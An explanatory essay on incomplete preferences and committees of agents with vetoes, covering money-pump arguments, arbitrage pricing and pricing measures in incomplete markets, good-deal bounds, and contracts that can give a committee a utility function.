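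In a reply to another comment, Wentworth states his claim more precisely, saying that a market always has a definite preference between total portfolios but not always between ways of dividing them among owners. If someone offers $5,000 for five Apple shares, the shares can come from many different owners, who can split the money in many ways. The barter example suggests that even the preference between total portfolios is definite only once we know who owns what.

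One speaker in the dialogue proposes that the market have preferences over who gets which goods, not just over the totals. This removes the hidden state, but under the veto rule the market still has no utility function. Each man vetoes giving the other a slice for nothing, even if the other would also get a free drink from outside. The pair therefore have a preference gap between the two ways of dividing the slices.

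## Why does ruling out arbitrage leave a range of prices in an incomplete market?

Arbitrage, the money pump of finance, is a set of trades that costs nothing, can't lose money, and makes money in at least one possible outcome. If market prices allow arbitrage, a trader can repeat the trades and keep taking money from the people who deal at those prices.

Ruling out arbitrage fixes the price of every asset only in a complete market, where traders can reproduce every possible payoff with assets that already have prices. In an incomplete market, some assets could have any price within a range without giving anyone an arbitrage.

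### An option with no single price

Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth $120, $100 or $80 tomorrow. Traders can buy it, sell it short (sell a borrowed share today and buy one tomorrow to return), and borrow or lend cash at zero interest. A bank offers a call option, the right to buy one share tomorrow for $100. The option pays $20 if the share rises and nothing otherwise.

A pricing measure is a set of probabilities under which every traded asset costs what it pays on average, after discounting for interest. Every possible outcome must have a probability above zero. For the share to cost $100, a rise and a fall of $20 must be equally likely. Call the probability of each q. The share then stays at $100 with probability 1 − 2q, so q can be anything between 0 and 1/2. The option's average payoff is 20q, so it can be anything between $0 and $10.

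These probabilities needn't match what anyone believes. Suppose every investor thinks the share has a 50 per cent chance of rising and a 20 per cent chance of falling. They expect it to be worth $106, but pay only $100 because they dislike the risk. Their probabilities aren't a pricing measure, because every pricing measure here makes a rise and a fall equally likely.

To see why the option can't cost $10 or more, suppose a trader borrows $40 and buys half a share.

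| | Share at $120 | Share at $100 | Share at $80 | Cost today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half a share | $60 | $50 | $40 | $50 |
| Loan | −$40 | −$40 | −$40 | −$40 |
| Together | $20 | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Option | $20 | $0 | $0 | ? |

The half share and the loan together pay at least as much as the option in every outcome, so they cover it. If the option sells for $12, the trader can sell it, spend $10 on the cover and keep $2, plus another $10 if the share doesn't move. If it sells for $10, she keeps nothing today, but she can't lose and still gains $10 tomorrow if the share doesn't move. At $0, anyone can take the option for free and profit if the share rises.

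In *The Fundamental Theorems of Prevision and Asset Pricing*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2006) relate arbitrage to coherence, the test that the statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed for a bettor's prices. With finitely many outcomes, coherence rules out only prices that let someone make the bettor lose in every outcome, so it allows $0, $10 and every price in between.

The range comes from the third outcome. If the share could only rise or fall, q would have to be 1/2, and the option would have to cost $10. The half share and the loan would then reproduce the option's payoff exactly.

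### The cheapest cover

No other cover costs less than $10. Suppose a cover consists of *a* shares and *b* dollars, where a negative *b* is a loan. It must pay at least $20 if the share rises and at least nothing if it falls:

120a + b ≥ 20 and 80a + b ≥ 0

Averaging the two gives 100a + b ≥ 10, and the left-hand side is what the cover costs today.

The same reasoning works for any payoff X. Under every pricing measure Q, the cost of a cover equals its average payoff, which is at least the average payoff of X. So no cover can be cheaper than the highest price that any pricing measure gives X. A duality theorem adds that the cheapest cover costs exactly this much:

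lowest cost of covering X = highest value of E_Q[X] over all pricing measures Q

(If no single measure reaches the highest value, as here, that value is the limit the measures approach.) Nicole El Karoui and Marie-Claire Quenez studied this price range in 1995 for markets in which people trade continuously. They found that the upper end is the smallest price that lets the seller hedge completely. The lower end is the most a buyer can raise today through trades whose debts the option's payoff is certain to cover tomorrow. Here she can raise nothing. If the share stays at $100, any mix of shares and cash keeps its value, so she would still owe whatever she had raised, and the option would pay nothing.

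The range can be very wide. *Gain, Loss, and Asset Pricing* (Bernardo and Ledoit, 2000) considers an option on a share in a standard model of share prices, but with no trading between today and the option's expiry. If the interest rate is zero and the option gives the right to buy the share at today's price, the option can have any price from zero to the price of the share without creating an arbitrage.

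### The two fundamental theorems

Two theorems describe the general case:

1. A market has no arbitrage exactly when it has at least one pricing measure.
2. A market without arbitrage has only one pricing measure exactly when it is complete.

Half of the first theorem is easy to prove. Under a pricing measure, any portfolio that costs nothing has an average payoff of zero, so if it gains money in one outcome, it must lose money in another. The proof that the committee can't be money-pumped was similar, but it put positive weights on members instead of outcomes.

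Geometry shows why ruling out arbitrage guarantees a pricing measure, and also explains the range of prices. Each payoff can be treated as a point in space, with one coordinate for each of tomorrow's three outcomes. Someone who buys *a* shares entirely with borrowed money gets (20a, 0, −20a), so the payoffs available at no upfront cost form a line through the origin. If there is no arbitrage, this line meets the region without negative coordinates only at the origin. We can then find a plane that contains the line and meets that region only at the origin. The direction perpendicular to this plane has three positive coordinates, and if we scale them to add up to 1, they are a pricing measure.

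Many such planes contain the same line, so there are many pricing measures. Adding an asset that shares and cash can't reproduce turns the line into a plane, which has only one perpendicular direction. That leaves a single pricing measure, which fixes the price of the option and everything else.

*The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions* (2023) treats de Finetti as the founder of arbitrage theory because he was the first to connect fair pricing to the possibility of a sure gain. Duffie (1994) credits *Martingales and arbitrage in multiperiod securities markets* (Harrison and Kreps, 1979) with introducing pricing measures in more or less their final form, under the name "equivalent martingale measures". Schachermayer says in *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* that Michael Harrison and Stanley Pliska proved the first theorem in 1981, for finitely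 many outcomes and trading dates. Abner Shimony and John Kemeny had proved a similar result about bets in 1955.

The first theorem is much harder to prove when trading is continuous. A gambler with unlimited credit could double her bet after every loss until she won, so the theorem has to limit how much traders can owe. Even with that limit, ruling out arbitrage isn't quite enough, so the general version that Freddy Delbaen and Schachermayer proved in 1994 also rules out sequences of trades that approach an arbitrage as their possible losses shrink to zero. Schachermayer suggests thinking of the remaining loss as one cent.

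Constantinides also relied on completeness to price assets from a single consumer's preferences. Markets are complete in the Black–Scholes model, where a trader can reproduce an option by continually adjusting how many shares she holds. Schachermayer warns that such models can give the false impression that traders can do this in real markets.

### Pricing measures as a committee

Wentworth's post *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* presents the first theorem as a missing step in the usual arguments for expected utility. It mentions that more than one probability distribution may fit the prices, and compares each to a different prior, or set of starting beliefs. We can therefore imagine a committee with one member for each pricing measure. Each member values a deal by its average payoff under her own probabilities, and the committee accepts a deal only if every member expects to gain.

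In the share example, David and John can replace the whole committee because every other member's valuation is a weighted average of theirs. David is certain that the share will stay at $100, and John is certain that it will move, with a rise and a fall equally likely. David values the option at $0 and John values it at $10, so at any price in between, David vetoes buying it and John vetoes selling it.

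This committee accepts some deals that could lose money on their own. For example, a deal might pay $30 if the share rises, pay $5 if it stays put, and lose $10 if it falls. David values the deal at $5 and John at $10, so both approve. If they also sell one share short, they gain $10 if the share rises, $5 if it stays put, and $10 if it falls. In this example, the committee accepts exactly those deals that trading in shares can turn into an arbitrage.

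Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, studies a more general version in which members can differ in both probabilities and utilities. He calls this a "multi-Bayesian interpretation" of incomplete preferences and mentions its use in pricing assets in incomplete markets.

The comparison fails when the members are investors with their own money. Disagreement that would stop a committee from trading on its joint account gives them a reason to trade with each other. If David thinks the option is worth $3 and John thinks it is worth $7, David can sell it to John for $5, and both expect to gain. So the range from $0 to $10 doesn't imply that nobody will buy or sell the option.

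Arbitrage pricing in incomplete markets also fails to model the incentives to buy or sell options, according to King, who analyses hedging as an optimisation problem. He extends the model to include what people already owe. For example, someone who must pay $20 if the share rises might pay $8 for an option that covers the debt, even if she thinks a rise is unlikely.

### What happens when the option trades

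Suppose people start trading the option at $4. Then 20q = 4, so q = 0.2, and the only remaining pricing measure assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to a rise, no change and a fall. In the committee picture, that price rules out every member but one.

The market is now complete. For example, a contract might pay $10 if the share stays at $100 and nothing otherwise. A trader can reproduce it by buying the half share with its loan for $10 and selling the option for $4. The contract must therefore cost $6, which is also its average payoff under the new probabilities.

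Ruling out arbitrage fixed some relations between prices before the call had a price. A put option, the right to *sell* a share for $100, pays $20 if the share falls. Since a rise and a fall have the same probability under every pricing measure, the call and the put had to cost the same, though that cost could be anything between $0 and $10. Once the call trades at $4, the put must also trade at $4.

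Ruling out arbitrage doesn't fix the option's price at $4. If people had started trading it at $7, the contract for an unchanged share would cost $3 instead of $6. The option's price depends on people's beliefs, wealth and attitudes to risk. It can also move from $4 to $7 later without there being an arbitrage at either price.

### Ruling out deals that are too good

A market without arbitrage may still offer deals that seem too good to last. *The Theory of Good-Deal Pricing in Financial Markets*, by Černý and Hodges, gives the example of a claim that costs nothing and is equally likely to earn $1,000 or lose $1. It isn't an arbitrage, because it can lose money, but few people would expect a market to offer it. Analysts can therefore narrow the range of prices by ruling out such "good deals" as well.

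Bernardo and Ledoit compare what a deal gains on average with what it loses on average. In the simplest case, their benchmark is an investor who cares only about expected money and thinks all three outcomes are equally likely. Suppose she buys the option for $4 and sells half a share short. She gains $6 if the share price moves up or down and loses $4 if it stays the same. Her gains average $4 across the three outcomes and her losses average $1.33, so the gain-loss ratio is 3.

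If the market never offers her a ratio above some limit L, the option must cost between 20/(L + 2) and 20L/(2L + 1) dollars.

| Limit on the gain-loss ratio | Lowest price | Highest price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $6.67 | $6.67 |
| 2 | $5.00 | $8.00 |
| 3 | $4.00 | $8.57 |
| 10 | $1.67 | $9.52 |
| None | Just above $0 | Just below $10 |

A limit of 1 leaves only the benchmark investor's own valuation. Looser limits admit committee members whose probabilities are further from hers.

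In *Beyond Arbitrage*, Cochrane and Saa-Requejo (2000) limit the Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's average gain above the riskless return by the standard deviation of its return. They keep the ban on arbitrage as a separate condition because an arbitrage can have a low Sharpe ratio. For example, a free lottery ticket with a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning $1,000 is an arbitrage, but its Sharpe ratio is about 0.01, because the average gain is 10 cents and the standard deviation is about $10.

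Černý and Hodges develop a theory that covers both methods. They prove that, under some technical conditions, any market without good deals can be completed by adding new assets without creating a good deal. This resembles the result that preferences without cycles always have a completion. They also find that the option has a single price only if traders can reproduce it from existing assets, so ruling out good deals usually narrows the range but still leaves more than one price.

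The narrower range is only as reliable as the benchmark and the limit. An analyst who chose a limit of 2 would have ruled out a price of $4 for the option. If the option did trade at $4, she might have misjudged how likely the share price was to stay the same, or how much investors minded losing money in that outcome.

### Investors who have preference gaps

A range of prices can also arise in a complete market, where no assets are missing, if investors can't rank some of their options. *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets* (Rigotti and Shannon, 2005) studies investors with Bewley's preferences, which have these gaps because each investor considers a set of probabilities. In the model, the gaps create a range of equilibrium prices.

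Suppose David and John care only about expected money and are considering the ticket that pays $10 if it rains. David thinks the chance of rain is between 40 and 60 per cent, and John thinks it is between 50 and 70 per cent.

| | Prefers to buy below | Prefers to sell above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| David | $4 | $6 |
| John | $5 | $7 |

At any price from $5 to $6, neither man prefers trading to keeping what he has, so every price in this range is an equilibrium. If they also follow Bewley's inertia assumption, they don't trade. Without that assumption, David might buy a ticket from John for $5.50, and neither would then prefer to reverse the trade, so the equilibrium wouldn't determine who holds the tickets either.

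If a ticket pays $10 when it rains, and David puts the chance of rain at exactly 50 per cent and John at exactly 60, both would be happy to bet at any price between $5 and $6. Their preference gaps remove this incentive because their forecasts are ranges that overlap. If John instead thought the chance of rain was between 65 and 75 per cent, the ranges would no longer overlap, and David could sell him a ticket for $6.25.

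Rigotti and Shannon prove that this kind of uncertainty makes equilibrium prices and allocations indeterminate whatever the investors own at the start. But a little uncertainty has only a small effect. If both men thought the chance of rain was between 49 and 51 per cent, prices could range only from $4.90 to $5.10. *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets* also gives conditions under which investors don't trade some assets at all.

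Observing a trade doesn't remove this range. The ticket could sell for $5.50 today and $5.20 tomorrow with no weather news and no change in anyone's preferences. It would take separate evidence to show that preference gaps explain why people rarely trade some real assets, since fees and the difficulty of finding a buyer also discourage trade.

Bewley's investors may be too willing to make large bets. In the rain example, someone who accepts a bet at one size must accept it at every size. Hill (2016) objects to this in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*. Suppose someone has seen nine black and six white balls drawn from an urn. She might accept a bet that wins $15 if the next ball is black and loses $10 if it is white, but have no preference about whether to take the same bet with $1.5 million to win and $1 million to lose. In Hill's theory, she needs more confidence in her beliefs when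 more is at stake, as if a large bet needed the approval of more committee members than a small one. He shows that this makes it harder for traders to reach a Pareto optimal allocation through trades that benefit everyone involved.

Hill also finds it plausible that she would prefer each small increase in the bet to no increase. A trader could then raise the stakes $15 and $10 at a time until she held the million-dollar bet, which she might have refused as a single offer. She wouldn't have suffered a sure loss, because the next ball might be black, but the bet she ended up with would have depended on the size of each offer.

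## What gains does a committee miss by refusing every disputed trade?

A trader can't lead John and David to a sure loss, because one of them always vetoes a swap along the way. The same vetoes can also keep them from getting a pizza they both prefer. Suppose they have a mushroom pizza. A diner at the next table will trade her anchovy pizza for it, and her friend will trade his pepperoni pizza for an anchovy one but not for a mushroom one. Two swaps would get John and David the pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom, but John vetoes the first swap and they eat the mushroom. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell use this missed trade as the starting point for their argument that the committee could do better.

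This couldn't happen with the waiter once he had offered pepperoni, because he would replace whatever pizza they held. The friend, however, trades only with people who have anchovy.

### One rule in two trees

The swap from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni is the mirror image of a money pump that Gustafsson credits to Ruth Chang (1997). The second swap in Chang's tree leads to a slightly worse version of what the agent held at the start, which Gustafsson calls a souring, while the second swap in the pizza tree leads to a slightly better version, which he calls a sweetening.

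```
SOURING                            SWEETENING

Hold pepperoni                     Hold mushroom
 |-- refuse: pepperoni              |-- refuse: mushroom
 |-- swap for anchovy               |-- swap for anchovy
      |-- refuse: anchovy                |-- refuse: anchovy
      |-- swap: mushroom                 |-- swap: pepperoni
```

Where the agent ends up depends on how it decides. The last three rows of the table assume a single agent who looks ahead.

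| Who decides | Souring tree | Sweetening tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| John and David, each with a veto | Pepperoni | Mushroom |
| A coin toss at every preference gap | Pepperoni 1/2, anchovy 1/4, mushroom 1/4 | Mushroom 1/2, anchovy 1/4, pepperoni 1/4 |
| David alone | Anchovy | Anchovy |
| John alone | Pepperoni | Pepperoni |
| An agent who maximises the sum of their utilities | Pepperoni | Pepperoni |

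Both trees offer pepperoni, so an agent whose utility function ranks pepperoni above mushroom never ends with mushroom. The coin-tosser can end with mushroom in either tree. The committee never ends with mushroom in the souring tree but always does in the sweetening tree.

When John decides alone, he looks ahead and accepts anchovy, his least favourite of the three, because he knows he will then swap it for pepperoni. Looking ahead doesn't help the committee, because David would veto the swap to pepperoni. John foresees that they would be left with anchovy, so he vetoes the first swap.

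The missed gain can be large. Suppose the friend offers a mushroom pizza plus some cash for the anchovy, and David thinks anchovy is worth $2 more than mushroom. David will refuse $1.99 for himself, however much the friend offers John. The pair could therefore pass up $1.99 for David and $1,000 for John. (John would have every reason to offer David part of the thousand, but the veto rule by itself makes no provision for such deals.)

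### Free money left on the table

In the dialogue about the pepper and mushroom market, the speaker on Wentworth's side calls a system weakly efficient if nobody can pump resources out of it, and strongly efficient if it also takes every certain gain.

Suppose a trader refuses to trade a mushroom for a pepper, and also refuses to trade a pepper for two mushrooms. Together, the two trades would have left him with one more mushroom and the same number of peppers, so he has passed up a free mushroom. He hasn't lost anything to a money pump, but he isn't strongly efficient.

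A market can fail in the same way even if we keep track of who owns what. Someone offers a trade in which Alice loses one pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms, and another in which Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they had accepted both, Alice would have gained two peppers and Bob would have lost nothing.

The speaker on Wentworth's side thinks weak efficiency is common because of competition, since a system that anyone can pump soon loses whatever it controls. He sees no equally strong pressure toward strong efficiency, and expects bacteria, human organs and real financial markets to lack it. His opponent replies that clever enough participants would find a way to take the free peppers, and expects very capable AI systems not to pass up free valuables. But he accepts that many existing systems are worse at taking guaranteed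 gains than at avoiding money pumps.

Competition puts some pressure on a system that misses gains, because a rival that takes them will grow faster. But this pressure requires such a rival, while a single alert trader is enough to ruin a system that can be pumped. The dialogue contains no data on how often real markets miss such gains, so the disagreement about them is largely over what people expect.

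### Gustafsson's case for complete preferences

Gustafsson argues for a much stronger conclusion, that rationality rules out preference gaps altogether. The souring tree can't establish this by itself, because it permits a loss without forcing one. He therefore argues first that a rational agent with gaps would refuse to enter the souring tree, and then that the same caution will cost her money in a longer tree.

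For the first stage, return to the lawyer who could swap her job for the clarinettist's, and then swap that for her old job less a dollar. A few dollars either way don't close her preference gap. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Making both swaps is irrational, because she could have kept the lawyer's job and the dollar.
2. If nothing is wrong with her beliefs and preferences, an irrational series of choices must include an irrational choice.
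3. The second swap isn't irrational. By then she can no longer keep her original job, and she has no preference between the two options that remain.
4. So if she makes both swaps, the first was the irrational one.
5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what she will in fact do later. The first swap is therefore irrational even if she would have stopped at the clarinet.

This gives a rule of precaution, that an agent should pass up an option for a later choice between a worse version of it and an alternative only if she prefers the alternative to the worse version.

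In the second stage, an exploiter has up to four offers and knows all of them in advance. If she accepts one, the meeting ends.

```
Offer 1 --refuse--> Offer 2 --refuse--> Offer 3 --refuse--> Offer 4 --refuse--> law
   |                   |                   |                   |
 accept              accept              accept              accept
   |                   |                   |                   |
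law, $1 paid        law, $2 paid        clarinet       clarinet, $1 paid
```

At the fourth offer she might choose either option, because she has no preference between law and the clarinet less a dollar. At the third she can take the clarinet for nothing or go on to a choice in which she might pay a dollar for it, so precaution requires her to take it now. The second offer is then a choice between law less $2 and the clarinet, and again she might choose either. At the first she can pay $1 to keep her job or go on to a choice in which she might pay $2 to keep it, so precaution requires her to pay the $1. She ends up with the job she already had and $1 less.

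Gustafsson adds that if small sums never close the gap, an exploiter can put many copies of this tree in a row and make the opening payment very large. He doesn't rely on a tree from Peter Hammond, in which either first move can lead to a loss, because the exploiter there might only end up trading one job for another.

The argument needs several further assumptions:

- If a gap survives a small worsening of one option, it also survives some small worsening of the other.
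- She stays rational, and expects to, at every offer she can reach without an irrational choice.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for what you could have kept by walking away.
- Someone could possibly face this tree, and preferences that would force her into irrationality there are irrational even if she never faces it.

### What depends on completeness

Gustafsson's defence of the other conditions for an expected-utility function rests on this argument, and his treatment of transitivity shows why.

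Suppose the job candidate prefers contract A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between A and C. These preferences aren't transitive, but they contain no cycle for the dean to exploit. Gustafsson creates one by attaching a one-dollar fee to A. The candidate still prefers A less a dollar to B, and B to C. But because he is indifferent between A and C, he prefers C to A less a dollar, which completes the cycle.

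If the candidate has a preference *gap* between A and C, the missing dollar needn't make the candidate prefer one to the other, and no cycle appears. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* therefore concludes that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rationality permits incomplete preferences. The argument works if rationality requires complete preferences but permits them to be indeterminate, meaning there may be no fact about how the candidate ranks two contracts.

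The argument against cycles of strict preference doesn't assume completeness, but it doesn't affect the committee, which has no such cycles.

### A fault in the preferences or in the rule?

Of two agents with the same preference gaps, one can lose a dollar in the souring tree while the other keeps it, because they act differently when they have no preference. A non-forcing pump might therefore seem to expose a flaw in an agent's rule for acting on its preferences, rather than in the preferences themselves.

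Gustafsson disagrees, arguing that once the lawyer has taken the clarinettist's job, her preferences give her no reason to refuse the second swap. Her original job is gone, and he thinks that letting it influence her next choice would be like taking a sunk cost into account. If a requirement ruled out the pair of swaps but neither swap on its own, she could never use it to decide what to do at any given moment.

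The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that this kind of reasoning treats agents as if they had no memory. The post is about the classic pump, but its objection also applies to the third step of Gustafsson's case against gaps. If the lawyer remembers what she gave up and may rationally refuse anything worse, the second swap can be the irrational one, and she doesn't need to avoid the first. She could also settle on a whole plan before the first offer. Gustafsson's case therefore depends heavily on his claim that only the options still open to her should count.

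Gustafsson also discusses a counterexample by Wlodek Rabinowicz that fits John and David exactly. Rabinowicz imagines an agent undecided between two complete rankings, and counts a choice as permitted if either ranking favours it. With the pizzas, David's ranking permits the swap from pepperoni to anchovy, and John's permits the swap from anchovy to mushroom. But both men prefer the pepperoni they started with to the mushroom they end up with. Gustafsson answers that the agent ought to have looked ahead, and that condemning only the pair of swaps gives her no guidance when she has to choose. The committee's fault was to let one member's approval decide a swap. It would have kept the pepperoni if it had required both members to approve.

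The long tree doesn't money-pump the committee either. Pepperoni can stand for the lawyer's job and anchovy for the clarinettist's, with fees too small to change either man's mind. John vetoes the anchovy at the third and fourth offers, and both men refuse to pay at the first two, so they keep the pepperoni without paying anything. Gustafsson would apply the rule of precaution even to someone certain of how she will break a tie later, because she could ignore her tie-breaking rule without being irrational. But John vetoes the anchovy because he prefers pepperoni, not to break a tie, so he would be acting against his own preferences if he let the pepperoni go.

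The pair still have no excuse for eating mushroom in the sweetening tree. Their refusal doesn't violate Gustafsson's ban on paying for what one could have kept, since they only walked away. He also denies that ending with less than one could have had is always irrational. Suppose an agent can accept another dollar as often as she likes, but can't spend any of the money until she stops. Wherever she stops, she could have had more, and a utility function wouldn't help her. The pair's case is different because their tree has only three endings, and one of them is better than mushroom for both.

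A preference gap alone doesn't produce this mistake. Gustafsson's broader version of his precaution rule forbids an option that might turn out worse than the alternative and couldn't turn out better. Suppose the lawyer can swap her job for the clarinettist's, and then swap that for the lawyer's job plus a dollar. If she refuses the first swap, she keeps her job. If she accepts, she ends up as either a clarinettist or a lawyer with an extra dollar, and she doesn't prefer her original position to either. The rule therefore forbids her to refuse. She may end up as a clarinettist, but she won't have passed up anything she prefers to that.

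The committee can't follow her, because at the second offer David will certainly keep the anchovy. Its members face something like a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and both do worse than if they had cooperated. Brian Hedden uses this comparison to defend individuals who fall into money pumps, treating a person at different times as different players. Gustafsson replies that the dilemma arises only because the players want different things, whereas a person in his trees wants the same thing throughout. But John and David want different things. Even if Gustafsson's argument succeeds for individuals, it doesn't show that either man has irrational preferences, since each has a complete ranking and follows it. The veto rule causes both the committee's preference gaps and its failure to get the pepperoni. If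 David could bind himself in advance to accept the second swap, John would have no reason to veto the first.

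## Will the members sign contracts that give the committee a utility function?

David could solve the sweetening tree by promising not to veto the pepperoni. Arguments of this kind convinced Wentworth that his 2019 post was wrong. *Why Not Subagents?* credits Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, with changing his mind, and argues that members who can make binding deals will fill in the committee's preference gaps until it has a utility function.

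*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* presents Soares's side of the argument. Alice and Bob each veto one of two trades that would together bring Alice two peppers. Soares replies that sensible traders would accept both trades and have Alice give Bob one of the peppers. If they can't pay each other, they can still agree in advance. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two trades an outsider will offer. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. Before the toss, both benefit from promising to accept whichever trade comes, because each then expects to gain about $500,000.

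### Swapping one veto for another

John and David could make a similar deal about pizza. Suppose that on half of all evenings they start with mushroom and someone offers them anchovy. On the other half they start with anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. Under the contract, John waives his veto over the first swap and David waives his over the second.

| Start and offer | Without the contract | David's and John's utility | With the contract | David's and John's utility |
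| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mushroom, offered anchovy | Mushroom | 1 and 2 | Anchovy | 3 and 1 |
| Anchovy, offered pepperoni | Anchovy | 3 and 1 | Pepperoni | 2 and 3 |
| Average | | 2 and 1.5 | | 2.5 and 2 |

Both men gain on average, but on any one evening the contract makes one of them worse off. They therefore have to sign before they know which pizza they will start with. Once the mushroom pizza is on the table, John's waiver would cost him 1 and David's would be worth nothing to him, so John won't sign. If they have anchovy, David won't. (A contract for many evenings is easier to agree on. John would sign even with the mushroom pizza in front of him if he expected more than two further dinners, since each of those brings him 0.5 on average.)

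### When the odds are uneven

The simple exchange fails if one kind of evening is much more common than the other, for example if the pair start with mushroom only a quarter of the time.

| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Only John waives | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Both waive | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
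| John waives, David waives with probability 1/3 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

David would refuse the contract in which both waive their vetoes, because he would give way three times as often as John. John would refuse the one in which only he waives his. Wentworth and Lorell propose deciding at random, when the pair sign, whether David keeps his veto. If he loses it with probability q, the pair end up with anchovy 1/4 + 3/4 × (1 − q) of the time. Setting this equal to the original 3/4 gives q = 1/3.

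If the contract keeps anchovy's share unchanged, we don't need to know how strongly either man feels about anchovy. The contract only replaces mushroom with pepperoni a quarter of the time, and both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom. With the utilities in the table, though, they would both gain from any q between 1/6 and 2/3. David wants a low q and John wants a high one, so they still have something to bargain over.

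### From one contract to a utility function

The general argument in *Why Not Subagents?* starts from any strongly incomplete triple, in which the members agree that B is better than A but the group doesn't rank C against either of them. The contract adds a preference for C over A with probability p, and a preference for B over C with probability q. The group ends up with C more often as p rises and less often as q rises.

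We first set both probabilities to 1 and compare C's share with its share before the contract. If the share is now too low, we keep p at 1 and reduce q. If it is too high, we keep q at 1 and reduce p. The share changes continuously, so by the intermediate value theorem it passes through its original level on the way. At that point, the contract has only moved some probability from A to B, which every member welcomes.

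So a group with a strongly incomplete triple always has an improving contract available. If its members keep signing improving contracts until none are left, no strongly incomplete triple can remain.

The remaining preferences have a utility function, because "no preference" now behaves like a tie. Suppose the group has no preference between x and y, and prefers z to x. It must have a preference between y and z, or the three would form a strongly incomplete triple. It can't prefer y to z, because it would then prefer y to x. So it prefers z to y. Options with no preference between them therefore compare in the same way with everything else, so we can group them, rank the groups and number them in order.

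This proof allows some small preference gaps to remain. If chance leaves David's veto in place, the pair still won't trade anchovy and pepperoni for each other, but we can give both the same number, since the pair now prefer each of them to mushroom. This no longer works if the menu also offers pepperoni plus a dollar. David vetoes that too, so anchovy is again unranked against two options, one of which is better than the other. The pair need a further contract for the dollar, and in principle one for every small improvement that someone might offer.

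### Where the weights come from

When the pair sign the contract with q = 1/3, they agree to a lottery over utility functions. With probability 1/3 they will rank pepperoni above anchovy, and otherwise they will rank the two toppings equally.

The lottery is nevertheless consistent with maximising a single utility function, which gives David's utility a weight of 2/3 and John's a weight of 1/3. Anchovy and pepperoni then both score 7/3, and mushroom scores 4/3. An agent who maximised this weighted sum would always switch from mushroom to anchovy. It wouldn't care whether it then switched to pepperoni, so it could leave that to chance.

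These weights depend on how often the restaurant starts the pair with mushroom. If it did so three quarters of the time instead of one quarter, John would give way more often, his waiver would be the partial one, and the weights would be 1/3 for David and 2/3 for John. The contract removes path dependence from the pair's later choices. But even if each man's tastes are fixed, the pair can acquire quite different utility functions depending on which offers they expected when they signed.

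They also give up the veto rule's protection of each member. Suppose they sign with q = 1/3, chance leaves David's veto in place, and they then face the sweetening tree. John must allow the trade of mushroom for anchovy, David vetoes the pepperoni, and John ends up with his least favourite of the three. Nobody can money-pump the pair, since they still never lower the weighted sum, but John must accept individual losses in return for better prospects.

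### Deals that nobody would sign

David and John may disagree about which offers are coming. If David thinks the chance of starting with mushroom is 1/4 and John thinks it is 2/3, each expects to be the one who usually gives way, and no pair of waiver probabilities suits both. *Why Not Subagents?* suggests that bets or insurance might save such a deal. A bet would work well here because John thinks mushroom is likely and David doesn't, so both would gladly bet on it, and John would win on exactly the evenings when his waiver leaves him worse off.

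Some offers may never come. If the pair always start with anchovy, David loses by waiving his veto and John has nothing to give in return. Their preference gap then survives, but they lose nothing that a contract could recover. In the comments on the post, Wentworth accepted that his argument supports only a weaker claim in this case, which is that a group can fill a gap that no offer will ever test, but is indifferent about whether to do so.

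One reader raised a harsher case, in which John and David are stranded on a desert island and a boat may come that will save only one of them. Neither will sign a contract under which the other is certain to be rescued, because no later trade can compensate the one who dies. The reader expected bargaining to break down and one of them to kill the other. But if a fight might kill them both, they would both do better to draw lots beforehand. The loser would then have no reason to honour the result, and nobody on the island could make him. Every contract in this argument needs an enforcer, but the veto rule doesn't, because each member only has to refuse what he dislikes.

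The island also differs from the pizzas because it has no option that corresponds to replacing mushroom with pepperoni. If the boat will certainly save one man, there are only two outcomes, and making either more likely hurts somebody. Lee, Kondor and Ngo find a similar threshold in a different model in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. Their agents are probability distributions over outcomes, and they merge by taking a weighted average of their log probabilities. A merger can strictly benefit every member when there are three or more outcomes, but not when there are two.

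### Contracts that people leave incomplete

People often leave gaps in contracts that they could easily have filled. Few contracts in 2020 had a clause about pandemics, and employers rarely tie wages to conditions in their industry. The usual explanation is that clauses take time and money to write. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023), in *More is Less*, argue that people might leave clauses out even if writing them took no time or money, because each clause gives the parties something new to argue from.

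In the model, a buyer always wants a basic product and sometimes needs an add-on. If the contract doesn't cover the add-on, the buyer and seller negotiate when the need arises. Each feels entitled to more than half of the gain, and whoever gets less than they feel entitled to does their part grudgingly, which hurts the other.

Suppose each side feels entitled to 60 per cent of the gain, and the add-on turns out to be worth $10 and to cost $6. The seller thinks a fair price is $8.40 and the buyer thinks it is $7.60. Now suppose the contract had set a price of $45 for one other event, in which the add-on would be worth $50 and cost $40. Each side would have gained $5 in that event. The actual total gain is $6 smaller, and each side thinks the other should bear 60 per cent of the drop. The seller therefore asks for $8.60 and the buyer offers $7.40, so the clause has widened their disagreement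 from 80 cents to $1.20.

The clause does prevent a $2 disagreement if the event it covers occurs. With these numbers, it is worth including only if that event is more than a fifth as likely as the other event. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart find more generally that parties with similar ideas of fairness should omit such clauses, while parties who each want nearly the whole gain should include them, since they will argue as much as possible anyway.

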